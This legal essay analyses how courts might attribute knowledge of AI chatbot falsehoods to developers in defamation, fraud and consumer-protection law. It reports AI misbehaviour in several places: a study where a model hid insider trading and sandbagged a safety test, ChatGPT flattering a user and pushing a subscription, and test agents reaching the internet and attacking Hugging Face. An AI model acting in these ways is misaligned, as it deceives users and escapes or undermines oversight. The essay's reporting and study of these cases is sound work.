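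*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) looks for some evidence of culpability in the AI's design without treating the AI as a person. In the paper's example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI, on its own initiative, deploys other AI programs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and nobody can sue the programs, so the AI's independence shields the people involved from liability.

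In response, Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI's observable characteristics. Courts would treat what the system pursues as a substitute for intent and its ability to predict results as a substitute for foresight. They would also use its safety features to help judge whether anyone met the standard of care. They would then map how the developer, the deployer, the user and the AI influenced one another, and divide responsibility among the people and companies involved.

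For the medical chatbot, a court might consider that training rewarded confident answers, that the model could often estimate its own chance of being right, and that nothing checked its answers before users saw them. This approach resembles the theory of systems intentionality that Justice Gordon used in Australia, but it focuses on the AI instead of the company's whole way of doing business. The evidence about safety features is the most reliable, because people decide which checks to build. A model's goals are a riskier substitute for intent, because training can produce results that the people running it didn't expect.

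### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to measure corporate knowledge. On this account, a company knows a fact to the extent that its people and technology can establish it quickly and reliably. A board that claims not to know a fact has a weaker excuse if a search could reliably find it in milliseconds than if archivists would have needed months.

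Perrier uses "pipeline" to mean a way of establishing a fact, which may include a search, an AI-generated summary and a check. Suppose the developer's software doesn't count complaints after all, but the company owns an AI tool that can find, count and check them. All the numbers here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *φ* | The fact in question | Users have made more than 100 complaints about wrong answers |
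| *π* | The pipeline | The AI tool |
| E[*T*] | The pipeline's expected cost, here in time | 6 minutes |
| *τ** | A reference time that suits the context | 60 minutes |
| *ε*(ret) | The error rate of the search | 5% |
| *ε*(gen) | The error rate of the AI-generated summary | 4% |
| *ε*(ver) | The error rate of the check | 2% |
| *θ* | The score at which the law would treat the company as knowing | 0.75 |

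The first step is to score the pipeline's speed as 1/(1 + E[*T*]/*τ**). Here that is 1/(1 + 6/60), or about 0.91. An instant answer would score 1, and one that took exactly the reference time would score 0.5.

Reliability is then (1 − *ε*(ret)) × (1 − *ε*(gen)) × (1 − *ε*(ver)), assuming that the three kinds of error are independent. The result is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.89, so the total error rate is about 11%. Multiplying speed by reliability gives the pipeline a score of 0.81.

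The company's score for the fact is the highest score of any pipeline available to it. Reading the complaints by hand might be 98% reliable but take 20 hours, which would score only 0.05, so the company's score is the AI tool's 0.81. Because the tool raises the score above the threshold of 0.75, the company "knows" about the complaints even if nobody has ever run the search, whereas it would not know without the tool. Perrier also combines the scores for many facts into an index of how much of the legally relevant information a company is able to know.

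The formula's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the reference time and the threshold. If the reference time were 10 minutes instead of 60, the AI tool's score would fall to 0.56 and the company would no longer count as knowing about the complaints, even though nothing inside the company had changed. Opposing experts could each produce a precise number that favored their side.

The formula also measures whether a company could find something out, which is closer to constructive than to actual knowledge. Perrier suggests that declining to run an easy search could become evidence of willful blindness. The ease of the search makes an innocent explanation less plausible, but *Global-Tech* would still require proof of what someone suspected.

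### When a model represents its own answer as false

The question is hardest for information inside the model. While a model writes an answer, it computes many numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read them. Suppose a model told a user that two drugs interact, but a probe showed that the model represented that claim as false. A claimant might argue that the developer's product knew the truth.

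In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden information in three open language models. They asked the models factual questions without letting them look anything up, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They then compared how well correct answers were ranked above incorrect ones by the probabilities the model assigned to each answer's words and by a probe of the model's activations. On average, the probe did 40% better, which would be the improvement if, for example, the probabilities ranked 50% of pairs correctly and the probe ranked 70% correctly. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

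Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research studied deception more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on an open model's activations, in one version using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in other situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. A probe set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still considered probes too weak to be a robust defense against deception.

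The experiments make the claimant's argument possible but don't establish it for an ordinary hallucination. When a model conceals insider trading, the relevant fact is in its instructions, but a model that invents a stranger's birthday may contain no information about the real date for its answer to contradict. A probe that separates true answers from false ones detects a pattern that correlates with falsehood. This doesn't show that the model believes anything or uses the pattern to generate its answers.

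Even a perfect probe would not answer the objection that no human could read the information before somebody built the probe. Otto can read his notebook, but a developer without a probe has only billions of numbers. If a court treated the contents of those numbers as the company's knowledge, it would be attributing to the company a fact that nobody there could have used. Strangely, a developer whose model gave a wrong answer would also be guilty of fraud if the model contained the correct answer, but not if the model lacked it.

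A further objection is that knowledge may have no legal significance if no person holds it. In fraud, knowledge matters because a person who knows that a statement is false can decide not to make it, and deserves blame for making it anyway. The trial judge in *Armstrong v Strain* required the seller to be fully conscious of the fact, and nobody is conscious of an activation inside a model. Calling the activation knowledge would let a claimant allege knowledge when nobody had the awareness that justifies blame.

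The objection is less convincing when knowledge only triggers a duty to act. If the law requires a report once a company knows of 100 complaints, its purpose is to get the company's information to a regulator. A total on an unread page serves that purpose as well as one an employee knows, because the company could report it the same day. A legislature could avoid the argument about knowledge by requiring a report once the company's records contain 100 complaints.

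Evidence about a model's internal representations should count against a developer once the developer can read them. Suppose its researchers build a probe that catches 60% of the chatbot's invented claims and wrongly flags 1% of its other answers. From then on, the company has a practical way to prevent harm, and a patient suing for negligence could ask why the company didn't use the probe.

Suppose the developer runs the probe on every answer from April. Each day it flags about 600 of the 1,000 answers that contain an invented claim and 490 of the 49,000 that don't, so about 55% of the flagged answers are false. If the head of product sees those figures and decides that users should receive the flagged answers without any warning, a claimant no longer needs to argue that the model knew anything, because the head of product knows that each flagged answer is more likely to be false than true.

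## Knowing that a model errs and knowing that one statement is false

A developer that runs a probe on every answer learns something about particular answers. Without a probe, the medical chatbot's developer knows only that about 1,000 of today's 50,000 answers contain an invented claim. Combining everything its employees know wouldn't identify the false answers, because nobody has read the day's answers.

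The developer can be almost certain that its model will invent some claims on any given day. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of containing an invented claim, the chance of a day without one is less than one in 10^400. But a randomly chosen answer has a 98% chance of containing no invented claim, and a lawsuit over a false statement usually concerns a single answer.

### Statistical knowledge

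The law professor Kenneth Simons examined this difference in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A company planning a huge construction project can predict with near certainty that some workers will be injured, which Simons calls statistical knowledge. A foreman who sends a worker under a beam that he knows is about to fall has individualized knowledge. Courts and most people blame the foreman far more than the company, and Simons defends that view with qualifications.

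One reason for the distinction is that a company can become certain of causing harm merely by growing. Suppose a small developer runs the same chatbot but gives only 50 answers a day. It has about a 36% chance of getting through a day without an invented claim, while the larger developer has practically none. If certainty about the total counted as knowledge, the larger developer would be a knowing wrongdoer each day and the smaller one would not, although both expose each user to the same risk. The smaller developer would also become a knowing wrongdoer if a court looked at a whole year instead of a day.

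The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, takes a similar position on intentional harm. Ordinarily, a person who is substantially certain of causing harm counts as intending it. The Restatement would limit that rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims in a localized area. The chatbot's users are too numerous and scattered to be such a class.

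But a developer can learn more about a narrower group of answers. Suppose evaluators ask 50 questions about one newly approved drug, and 45 of the chatbot's answers include a made-up interaction. The developer then has good reason to think that the next answer about that drug will be false. Its knowledge is still statistical, but an executive who saw this result could no longer plausibly claim to believe the chatbot's answers about the drug.

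### The clips on YouTube

A court has already ruled on general and specific knowledge in a major copyright case. The media company Viacom sued YouTube over tens of thousands of clips users had uploaded without permission. A US statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects websites from damages for users' uploads under certain conditions. A site loses that protection if it knows that material is infringing, or is aware of facts that make this apparent, and doesn't promptly remove it.

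YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that such estimates were not enough on their own for YouTube to lose its protection, because YouTube had to know or be aware of specific infringing clips. Fordham IPLJ's *With YouTube in Its Cites* (2012) explains the court's reasoning that the statute requires a site to remove infringing material, and a site can't remove a clip it hasn't identified.

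Viacom objected that this made the statute's second test, awareness of facts that make infringement apparent, redundant. The court answered that the two tests differ, although both concern specific clips. Actual knowledge depends on what the company itself believed about a clip, while the second test depends on whether the company knew facts that would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

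Willful blindness could also establish knowledge, but again only of specific infringements. Fenwick's *Copyright Alert Viacom v. YouTube* notes that YouTube had no duty to monitor its site for them.

Viacom had some evidence about particular clips. JD Supra's *Viacom Lives to Fight Another Day* quotes an internal YouTube message that proposed leaving material on the site until CNN's lawyers complained, then taking it down. The appeals court thought a jury could find that YouTube knew about a handful of specific clips, and sent the case back to determine whether Viacom was suing over any of them. In 2013 the trial judge ruled for YouTube. According to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*, the evidence established the volume of infringing clips but not that YouTube knew about individual ones.

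If an estimate of 75% was not specific knowledge, a 2% error rate isn't either. But the chatbot's developer could not claim the same protection. Congress wrote the statute for sites that host other people's material, and decided that they don't have to search it for infringements. The developer built and trained the system that writes the false answers, and no similar statute relieves it of a duty to check them. *Viacom* is most useful where the law requires a company to act on a particular item, since the company can't do that without knowing which item it is.

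### The newspaper's own files

Defamation is a good test of these ideas because it concerns particular statements. A claimant must generally prove that the defendant communicated a damaging falsehood about them to someone else. In the United States, private individuals can often win by also proving negligence, but public officials and public figures must prove actual malice.

In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court defined actual malice as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite the name, it doesn't require ill will. The Court explained in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a reckless publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth of what it published, so failing to investigate is not enough. The claimant must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

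*Sullivan* arose from a full-page 1960 newspaper advertisement that criticized the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement contained several errors, including a claim that the police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued the newspaper, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000.

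The New York Times had news stories in its files that contradicted an advertisement it had published, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove the newspaper knew of the errors. Actual malice had to be "brought home" to the people in the organization who were responsible for publishing the advertisement. They had relied on the good reputation of its listed sponsors, and the Court considered them negligent at most.

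This is hard to reconcile with adding employees' knowledge together. The reporters who wrote the earlier stories presumably knew the facts, and the advertising staff knew what the advertisement said, but the Court did not combine the two. It also refused to treat information in a company's archive as the company's knowledge, although some scholars now propose doing so for information on servers. The rule resembles the narrower approaches to investors' claims, which consider only what people connected to the statement knew.

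Nobody accepts or rejects a chatbot's individual answers the way an advertising manager accepts or rejects advertisements, so it is unclear who has "responsibility for the publication". The best candidates are the people with the power to correct the answers, because they may learn that a specific answer is false.

### The radio host and the invented embezzlement

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia trial court on May 19, 2025, is the most developed US ruling on a chatbot's false statement. Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and ChatGPT described Walters as "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters was not a party to the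 lawsuit and that nobody had accused him of this.

Riehl was on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. Riehl doubted the answer from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. OpenAI told the court that a line below the text box warned of possible "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Its terms of use required users to verify ChatGPT's output before publishing it, and another warning appeared when they logged in.

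Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI before trial on three independent grounds. First, the answer was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen the warnings and knew that the lawsuit was filed after the period covered by ChatGPT's training data.

The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer that operated a language model would be liable for every mistake, however careful it was. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

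Walters was a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations were industry-leading, and Walters did not call an expert to dispute this. Although OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, Cason found no evidence that anyone there "had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

The last ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

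Because the claim was so weak, the decision offers limited guidance for other cases. A better-prepared claimant could call an expert to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken, or could sue over an answer that its reader believed. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. And the ruling seems to imply that a developer's efforts to reduce hallucinations always rule out actual malice. That would be a mistake, because a company can spend millions reducing errors in general while knowingly leaving one falsehood in place.

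### When somebody complains

A complaint can tell a developer that a particular statement is false, which an error rate cannot. Suppose the medical chatbot tells users that a well-known pharmacologist faked a drug trial. Forty people a day ask about her, and the accusation appears in 30% of the answers, or 12 a day. She sends the developer a copy of one answer and proof that the accusation is false. Whoever reads her letter then knows that the statement is false and that the chatbot may repeat it.

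Learning of an error after publication is worse for a developer than for a newspaper. Actual malice depends on the publisher's state of mind at publication, and a newspaper that first learns of an error from a reader's letter has usually already printed it in good faith. A chatbot may repeat a false accusation to another user after its developer learns the truth, and each answer is arguably a new publication.

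Removing the falsehood is also harder for the developer. YouTube can delete a clip, but the model contains no stored sentence about the pharmacologist that an engineer can delete. Retraining might not remove the accusation and could introduce other errors. A simpler measure is a filter that checks answers for her name together with words about fraud. If it caught 95% of the false accusations, it would cut them from 84 a week to about four. Blocking every answer that contains her name would stop nearly all of them, but it would also block accurate information about her research.

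In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT blocked certain names, stopping mid-answer when it was about to write them. One was the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. A block like this also affects everyone else with the same name.

After notice, much depends on what the responsible people could have done and why they didn't do it. If a product manager reads the pharmacologist's proof, could install the filter in an afternoon and decides not to bother, a court could reasonably find actual malice in Tuesday's answers. If he installs the filter and four accusations a week still get through, he has been careful, or at worst negligent. And if the letter reaches only a support worker who has no power over the chatbot's answers, *Sullivan* may protect the company altogether.

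The case is harder if the filter works and the chatbot then generates a new false claim, such as that the pharmacologist took bribes, which nobody at the developer has seen. Her first letter still gave the company notice that the chatbot fabricates misconduct by her specifically, beyond the general knowledge that its answers can be wrong. The developer may not know that the bribery claim is false, but it has much more reason to doubt it than it had before she wrote.

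### The suits against Google and Meta

Several claimants have sued over similar falsehoods, but no US court has yet decided after a trial how notice affects a developer's liability.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that one summary named the company among businesses that the state's attorney general had sued over hidden fees and other practices, though he had not sued Wolf River. Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that Google moved the case from state to federal court in mid-2025. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google was at fault. If the courts consider Wolf River a private company rather than a public figure, it may need to prove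 only negligence, so its case could test a developer's duty of care more directly than *Walters* did.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The suit produced no ruling on the law. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck dropped the case after a settlement under which he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in AI.

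His case against Google has gone further. Starbuck alleges that he first complained publicly in December 2023 about answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and that a Google employee then exchanged emails with him. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 later answers, dated August 14 to October 17, which include invented accusations of rape and a shooting.

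A Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026). She accepted that Starbuck must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. But she could not rule out that his letters identified the same falsehoods, reached people who could correct them, and led to no action. She also would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the answers, since managing such a product is "certainly a team effort".

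The ruling shows only that Starbuck's claim could possibly succeed, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. The judge had not seen the letters, so she did not know which statements they mentioned. She also provisionally accepted Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. A chatbot that invents crimes may also have invented that confession, and Adams left the parties to investigate how it came about. The letters will be much better evidence if they named the falsehoods that Google's chatbots later repeated.

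James Keene's case in a federal court in Illinois shows why the wording of a complaint matters. Keene, a former FBI operative, says he told Google in May 2025 that its AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence. Google allegedly apologized privately for an unknown error. In September 2026 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed, and Keene amended his suit on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he now alleges an Overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026, more than a year after he first complained to Google, and that other Overviews called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin".

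If these allegations are true, the repeated life-sentence claim is his best evidence of actual malice, because Google had allegedly already admitted that the claim was wrong. The gun dealer and kingpin claims are new falsehoods, like the pharmacologist's bribes. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October. Earlier in the case, it relied on its warning that AI answers may contain mistakes.

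German courts can prohibit a company from repeating a false statement without first finding a guilty state of mind. On May 28, 2026, a Munich court temporarily prohibited Google from repeating specific false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and considered a disclaimer insufficient. Google said it would appeal, as Foo (2026) reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*. Such an order suits a falsehood that a model keeps repeating, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the earlier answers.

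### Whether a known error rate can be reckless

Most falsehoods never produce a complaint, so a claimant may have only the developer's error rate as evidence. Defendants have a good argument that this rate alone shouldn't establish recklessness. Newspaper editors know they will print some errors, but that doesn't mean they had serious doubts about each story. A developer whose chatbot is right 98% of the time can sincerely expect any given answer to be right. Treating the rate as proof of recklessness would also penalize developers for measuring it. AEI, a think tank that supports the result in *Walters*, argues that the decision encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them.

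Claimants can reply that people are often reckless without knowing whom they will hurt. Someone who drops bricks from a roof onto a busy street is reckless even if he doesn't know who is underneath. Similarly, suppose an editor learns that two of the 100 accusations in tomorrow's newspaper are invented, but doesn't know which two. If he prints all 100 without checking, most people would call him reckless, although each accusation is 98% likely to be true. The developer's model has the same 2% error rate, and the developer also publishes its statements without checking them.

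The editor and the developer differ mainly in how easily they can prevent the harm. The editor can hold the newspaper for a day and have reporters check 100 accusations. At the earlier estimate of five minutes an answer, the developer would need more than 4,000 hours of pharmacists' time to check one day's output, and users would no longer get immediate replies. Warnings are a partial substitute, but they protect only the people who read them, and they don't help the pharmacologist if users believe the accusation anyway.

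A known error rate alone should therefore not establish recklessness, and under *St. Amant* it almost certainly doesn't establish actual malice. It should count for more when it applies to a narrow group of answers, when those answers can do serious harm, and when the developer rejected a practical precaution. Suppose the evaluators find that when users ask whether a named doctor has committed misconduct, the chatbot invents an offense in 60% of its answers about doctors with clean records. An engineer proposes that it decline such questions unless it can cite an official record, but the head of product refuses because users like getting an answer. He doesn't know which doctor the chatbot will falsely accuse next, but he knows that a question about a doctor with a clean record will probably produce a false accusation. That is close to the knowledge that Cason found missing in *Walters*, and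 a court could attribute that knowledge to a specific person.

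## Consumer protection claims and the smaller part that knowledge plays in them

A regulator suing the medical chatbot's developer often would not need to prove that an executive knew about the false answers. Under most consumer protection statutes, a court decides whether a company's conduct was likely to mislead its customers, regardless of what anyone at the company believed. What the company knew mainly affects how much it has to pay.

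### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC, which enforces it, explained its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive or knew that a statement was false.

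This removes most of the difficulty over the developer's advertisement. The marketing writer's honest belief that the product was "reliable" is no defense, and the FTC would not have to add the evaluators' knowledge to the writer's. The developer could still argue about what buyers think, either that they would treat the word as puffery or that they would consider a product with a 2% error rate reliable.

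The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general content. It also settled with DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" and, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. A developer that has never measured its chatbot's errors is therefore in a worse position under section 5 than in a fraud case, because having no test results helps it deny knowledge but leaves it with no basis for claims about accuracy.

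The chatbot's answers don't fit the test as easily as the advertisement does. An invented drug interaction is probably material because it could persuade someone to buy a different medicine, but an invented birthday usually isn't. The FTC would have a better case against the practice of selling medical answers that nobody checks than against any single answer.

Knowledge matters when the FTC seeks a civil penalty. A first violation of section 5 usually leads only to an order to stop, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled out the agency's main shortcut for recovering consumers' money in court. The FTC can seek civil penalties, which were up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, in narrower circumstances.

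| What the company did | What the FTC must prove about its knowledge |
|---|---|
| Broke an FTC rule about a specific deceptive practice | "Actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied" from objective circumstances that the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it |
| Did something that the FTC had already condemned in a contested case against another company | Actual knowledge that the conduct was deceptive and unlawful |
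| Violated an FTC order against the company itself | Nothing |

Knowledge "fairly implied" is close to constructive knowledge. A court can find it from what a reasonable company in the same position would have realized, without identifying an employee who realized it. But the test applies only to violations of a rule. If the FTC had no rule on the accuracy of chatbots, the developer could avoid a penalty for its first advertisement even if its evaluators had known the error rate for a year.

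The FTC can give a company actual knowledge that certain conduct is unlawful by sending it a notice describing earlier decisions that condemned that conduct. In 2023 it sent notices about unsupported product claims to about 670 companies. A company that received one would struggle to deny knowing the law, although it could still dispute whether its own conduct was the kind those decisions condemned.

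In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean a company broke the law.

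### The hotel ranking

An Australian case shows how a company can be liable for its algorithm's output. Trivago's website compares booking sites' prices for hotel rooms. For each hotel, it displayed one offer prominently in green, and many users would have assumed it was the cheapest. But the algorithm that chose this offer gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click.

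In *ACCC v Trivago* (2020), a case brought by Australia's consumer regulator, the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and Trivago lost its appeal. In 66.8% of listings, the algorithm had highlighted an offer that cost more than another offer for the same hotel. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct whatever the company intended, so the judge considered how the algorithm worked and how ordinary users would understand the display. He did not need to find that any employee wanted travelers to overpay.

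In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The regulator had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. The company admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees for clicks on offers that were not the cheapest, and travelers had overpaid by about A$38 million. State of mind does matter when Australian judges set a penalty, because they consider whether the breach was deliberate and whether senior managers took part.

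The chatbot's developer would have a better case for a low penalty than Trivago did, because Trivago earned money from the clicks it misdirected and the developer may earn nothing from an invented drug interaction. The regulator would also have more to prove, because the chatbot's answers differ from one user to the next, while Trivago's green display carried much the same message in every listing. To challenge the answers together, the regulator would have to identify something they had in common, such as an impression that the chatbot had consulted a medical source.

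### The bereavement fare

Individual customers, too, can sometimes recover their losses without proving knowledge. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could book immediately and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for his flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

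In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since he had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

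The traveler didn't have to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew about the wrong answer, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The airline was also a deployer answering a question about its own policy, which made the answer easy to check and the duty of care easy to establish. A developer whose general chatbot misstated Air Canada's policy would have a stronger argument that it owed the traveler no such duty. The medical chatbot's developer falls between the two, because it sells answers on one subject to paying customers but can't look up every correct answer in its own files.

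### When the only loss is money

A plaintiff can sue for negligence or product liability without proving that the developer knew an answer was false. In a product liability case over a design defect, the court considers whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, often by asking whether a safer design was feasible. Knowledge can still matter, because many courts require makers to warn only about risks they knew of or could have discovered.

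Negligence and product liability claims work best for physical injuries. Suppose a chatbot falsely reports an interaction between two drugs. One user stops taking a heart medicine and is hospitalized, while another switches to an alternative that costs $600 more and works equally well. The first user may have a claim in negligence and possibly in product liability. The second has lost only money, and US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. They also restrict negligence claims for such losses, because a very large number of people can lose money from one careless statement.

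Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but many states allow it only against people who supply information for others' business decisions, or only for a small group of recipients. Consumer protection statutes cover some of the claims that these limits exclude. Florida's statute lets consumers sue for their actual losses, but not for personal injury or death. The user who spent $600 might therefore have a claim under it, while the user in hospital would need another legal basis to sue.

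### What Florida alleges

In 2026 state attorneys general began using these statutes against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices, and adds claims for negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance.

Florida's test for deception is nearly the same as the FTC's, but its penalty rule is much broader. A company can owe up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer statute, even if it has broken no specific rule and ignored no earlier order. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a company can owe the penalty for being careless.

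Florida mostly attacks what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. It objects to the company's assurances about safety and to advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but didn't warn that it makes mistakes. It also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as "a team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state uses the model's false answers largely as evidence that these claims were untrue. It mentions lawyers whom courts fined for relying on cases ChatGPT had invented, and a user seeking tax help whom ChatGPT told, "You do NOT need a CPA."

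In places, however, the state treats the outputs themselves as deceptive. It alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human characteristics by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. It also cites the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to Florida, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. Consumer law applies more easily to that statement than to most hallucinations, because it was false and led to a sale.

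To prove knowledge, Florida relies heavily on what OpenAI's staff said. It alleges that safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o before its 2024 launch, that Altman personally overruled them, and that the company spent one week on tests that should have taken months. It quotes Jan Leike, who led a safety team, as telling the board that OpenAI was putting "the product and revenue above all else".

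Florida also cites published research, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Users' conversations provide further evidence. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Most of this evidence is about danger and haste, and it is weaker on whether OpenAI knew how often ChatGPT gave wrong answers. Florida cites a study that found errors in about 45% of answers about the news, but that figure combines several chatbots. OpenAI's system cards, which include the company's own hallucination tests, would be better evidence, but the state doesn't cite them.

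The difference between carelessness and knowledge matters most for the fraud claim, which concerns OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that this was untrue. Proving that OpenAI should have known is enough for a penalty under the consumer statute, but fraud in Florida requires knowledge that the statement was false. If the state can prove only the former, it could win under the statute and lose on fraud over the same statement.

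### The suits that followed

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated the suits and used the same counsel, and that the suits share long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, but also that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* likewise presents that state's case as one about ChatGPT's safety.

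As in Florida, the states use the harmful answers mainly to contradict the company's claims. These answers include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. To show knowledge, the states cite whistleblowers and other insiders. Bernard and Hendrix write that these insiders' warnings indicate that OpenAI "should be aware" of the dangers. That wording suits a negligence-like standard, such as Arizona's penalty rule, which defines a willful violation as one that the company knew or should have known was prohibited. The states treat sycophancy, however, as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and keep them engaged. That allegation about purpose will be harder to prove.

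State attorneys general have also written to OpenAI and 12 other AI companies to express "serious concerns" about sycophantic outputs. A company that receives such a letter will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to know about the problem.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October, also under consumer protection law. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state accuses them of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. The state is challenging both the company's safety claims and the product's behavior.

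California's suit, announced in November, instead concerns deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit arose from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

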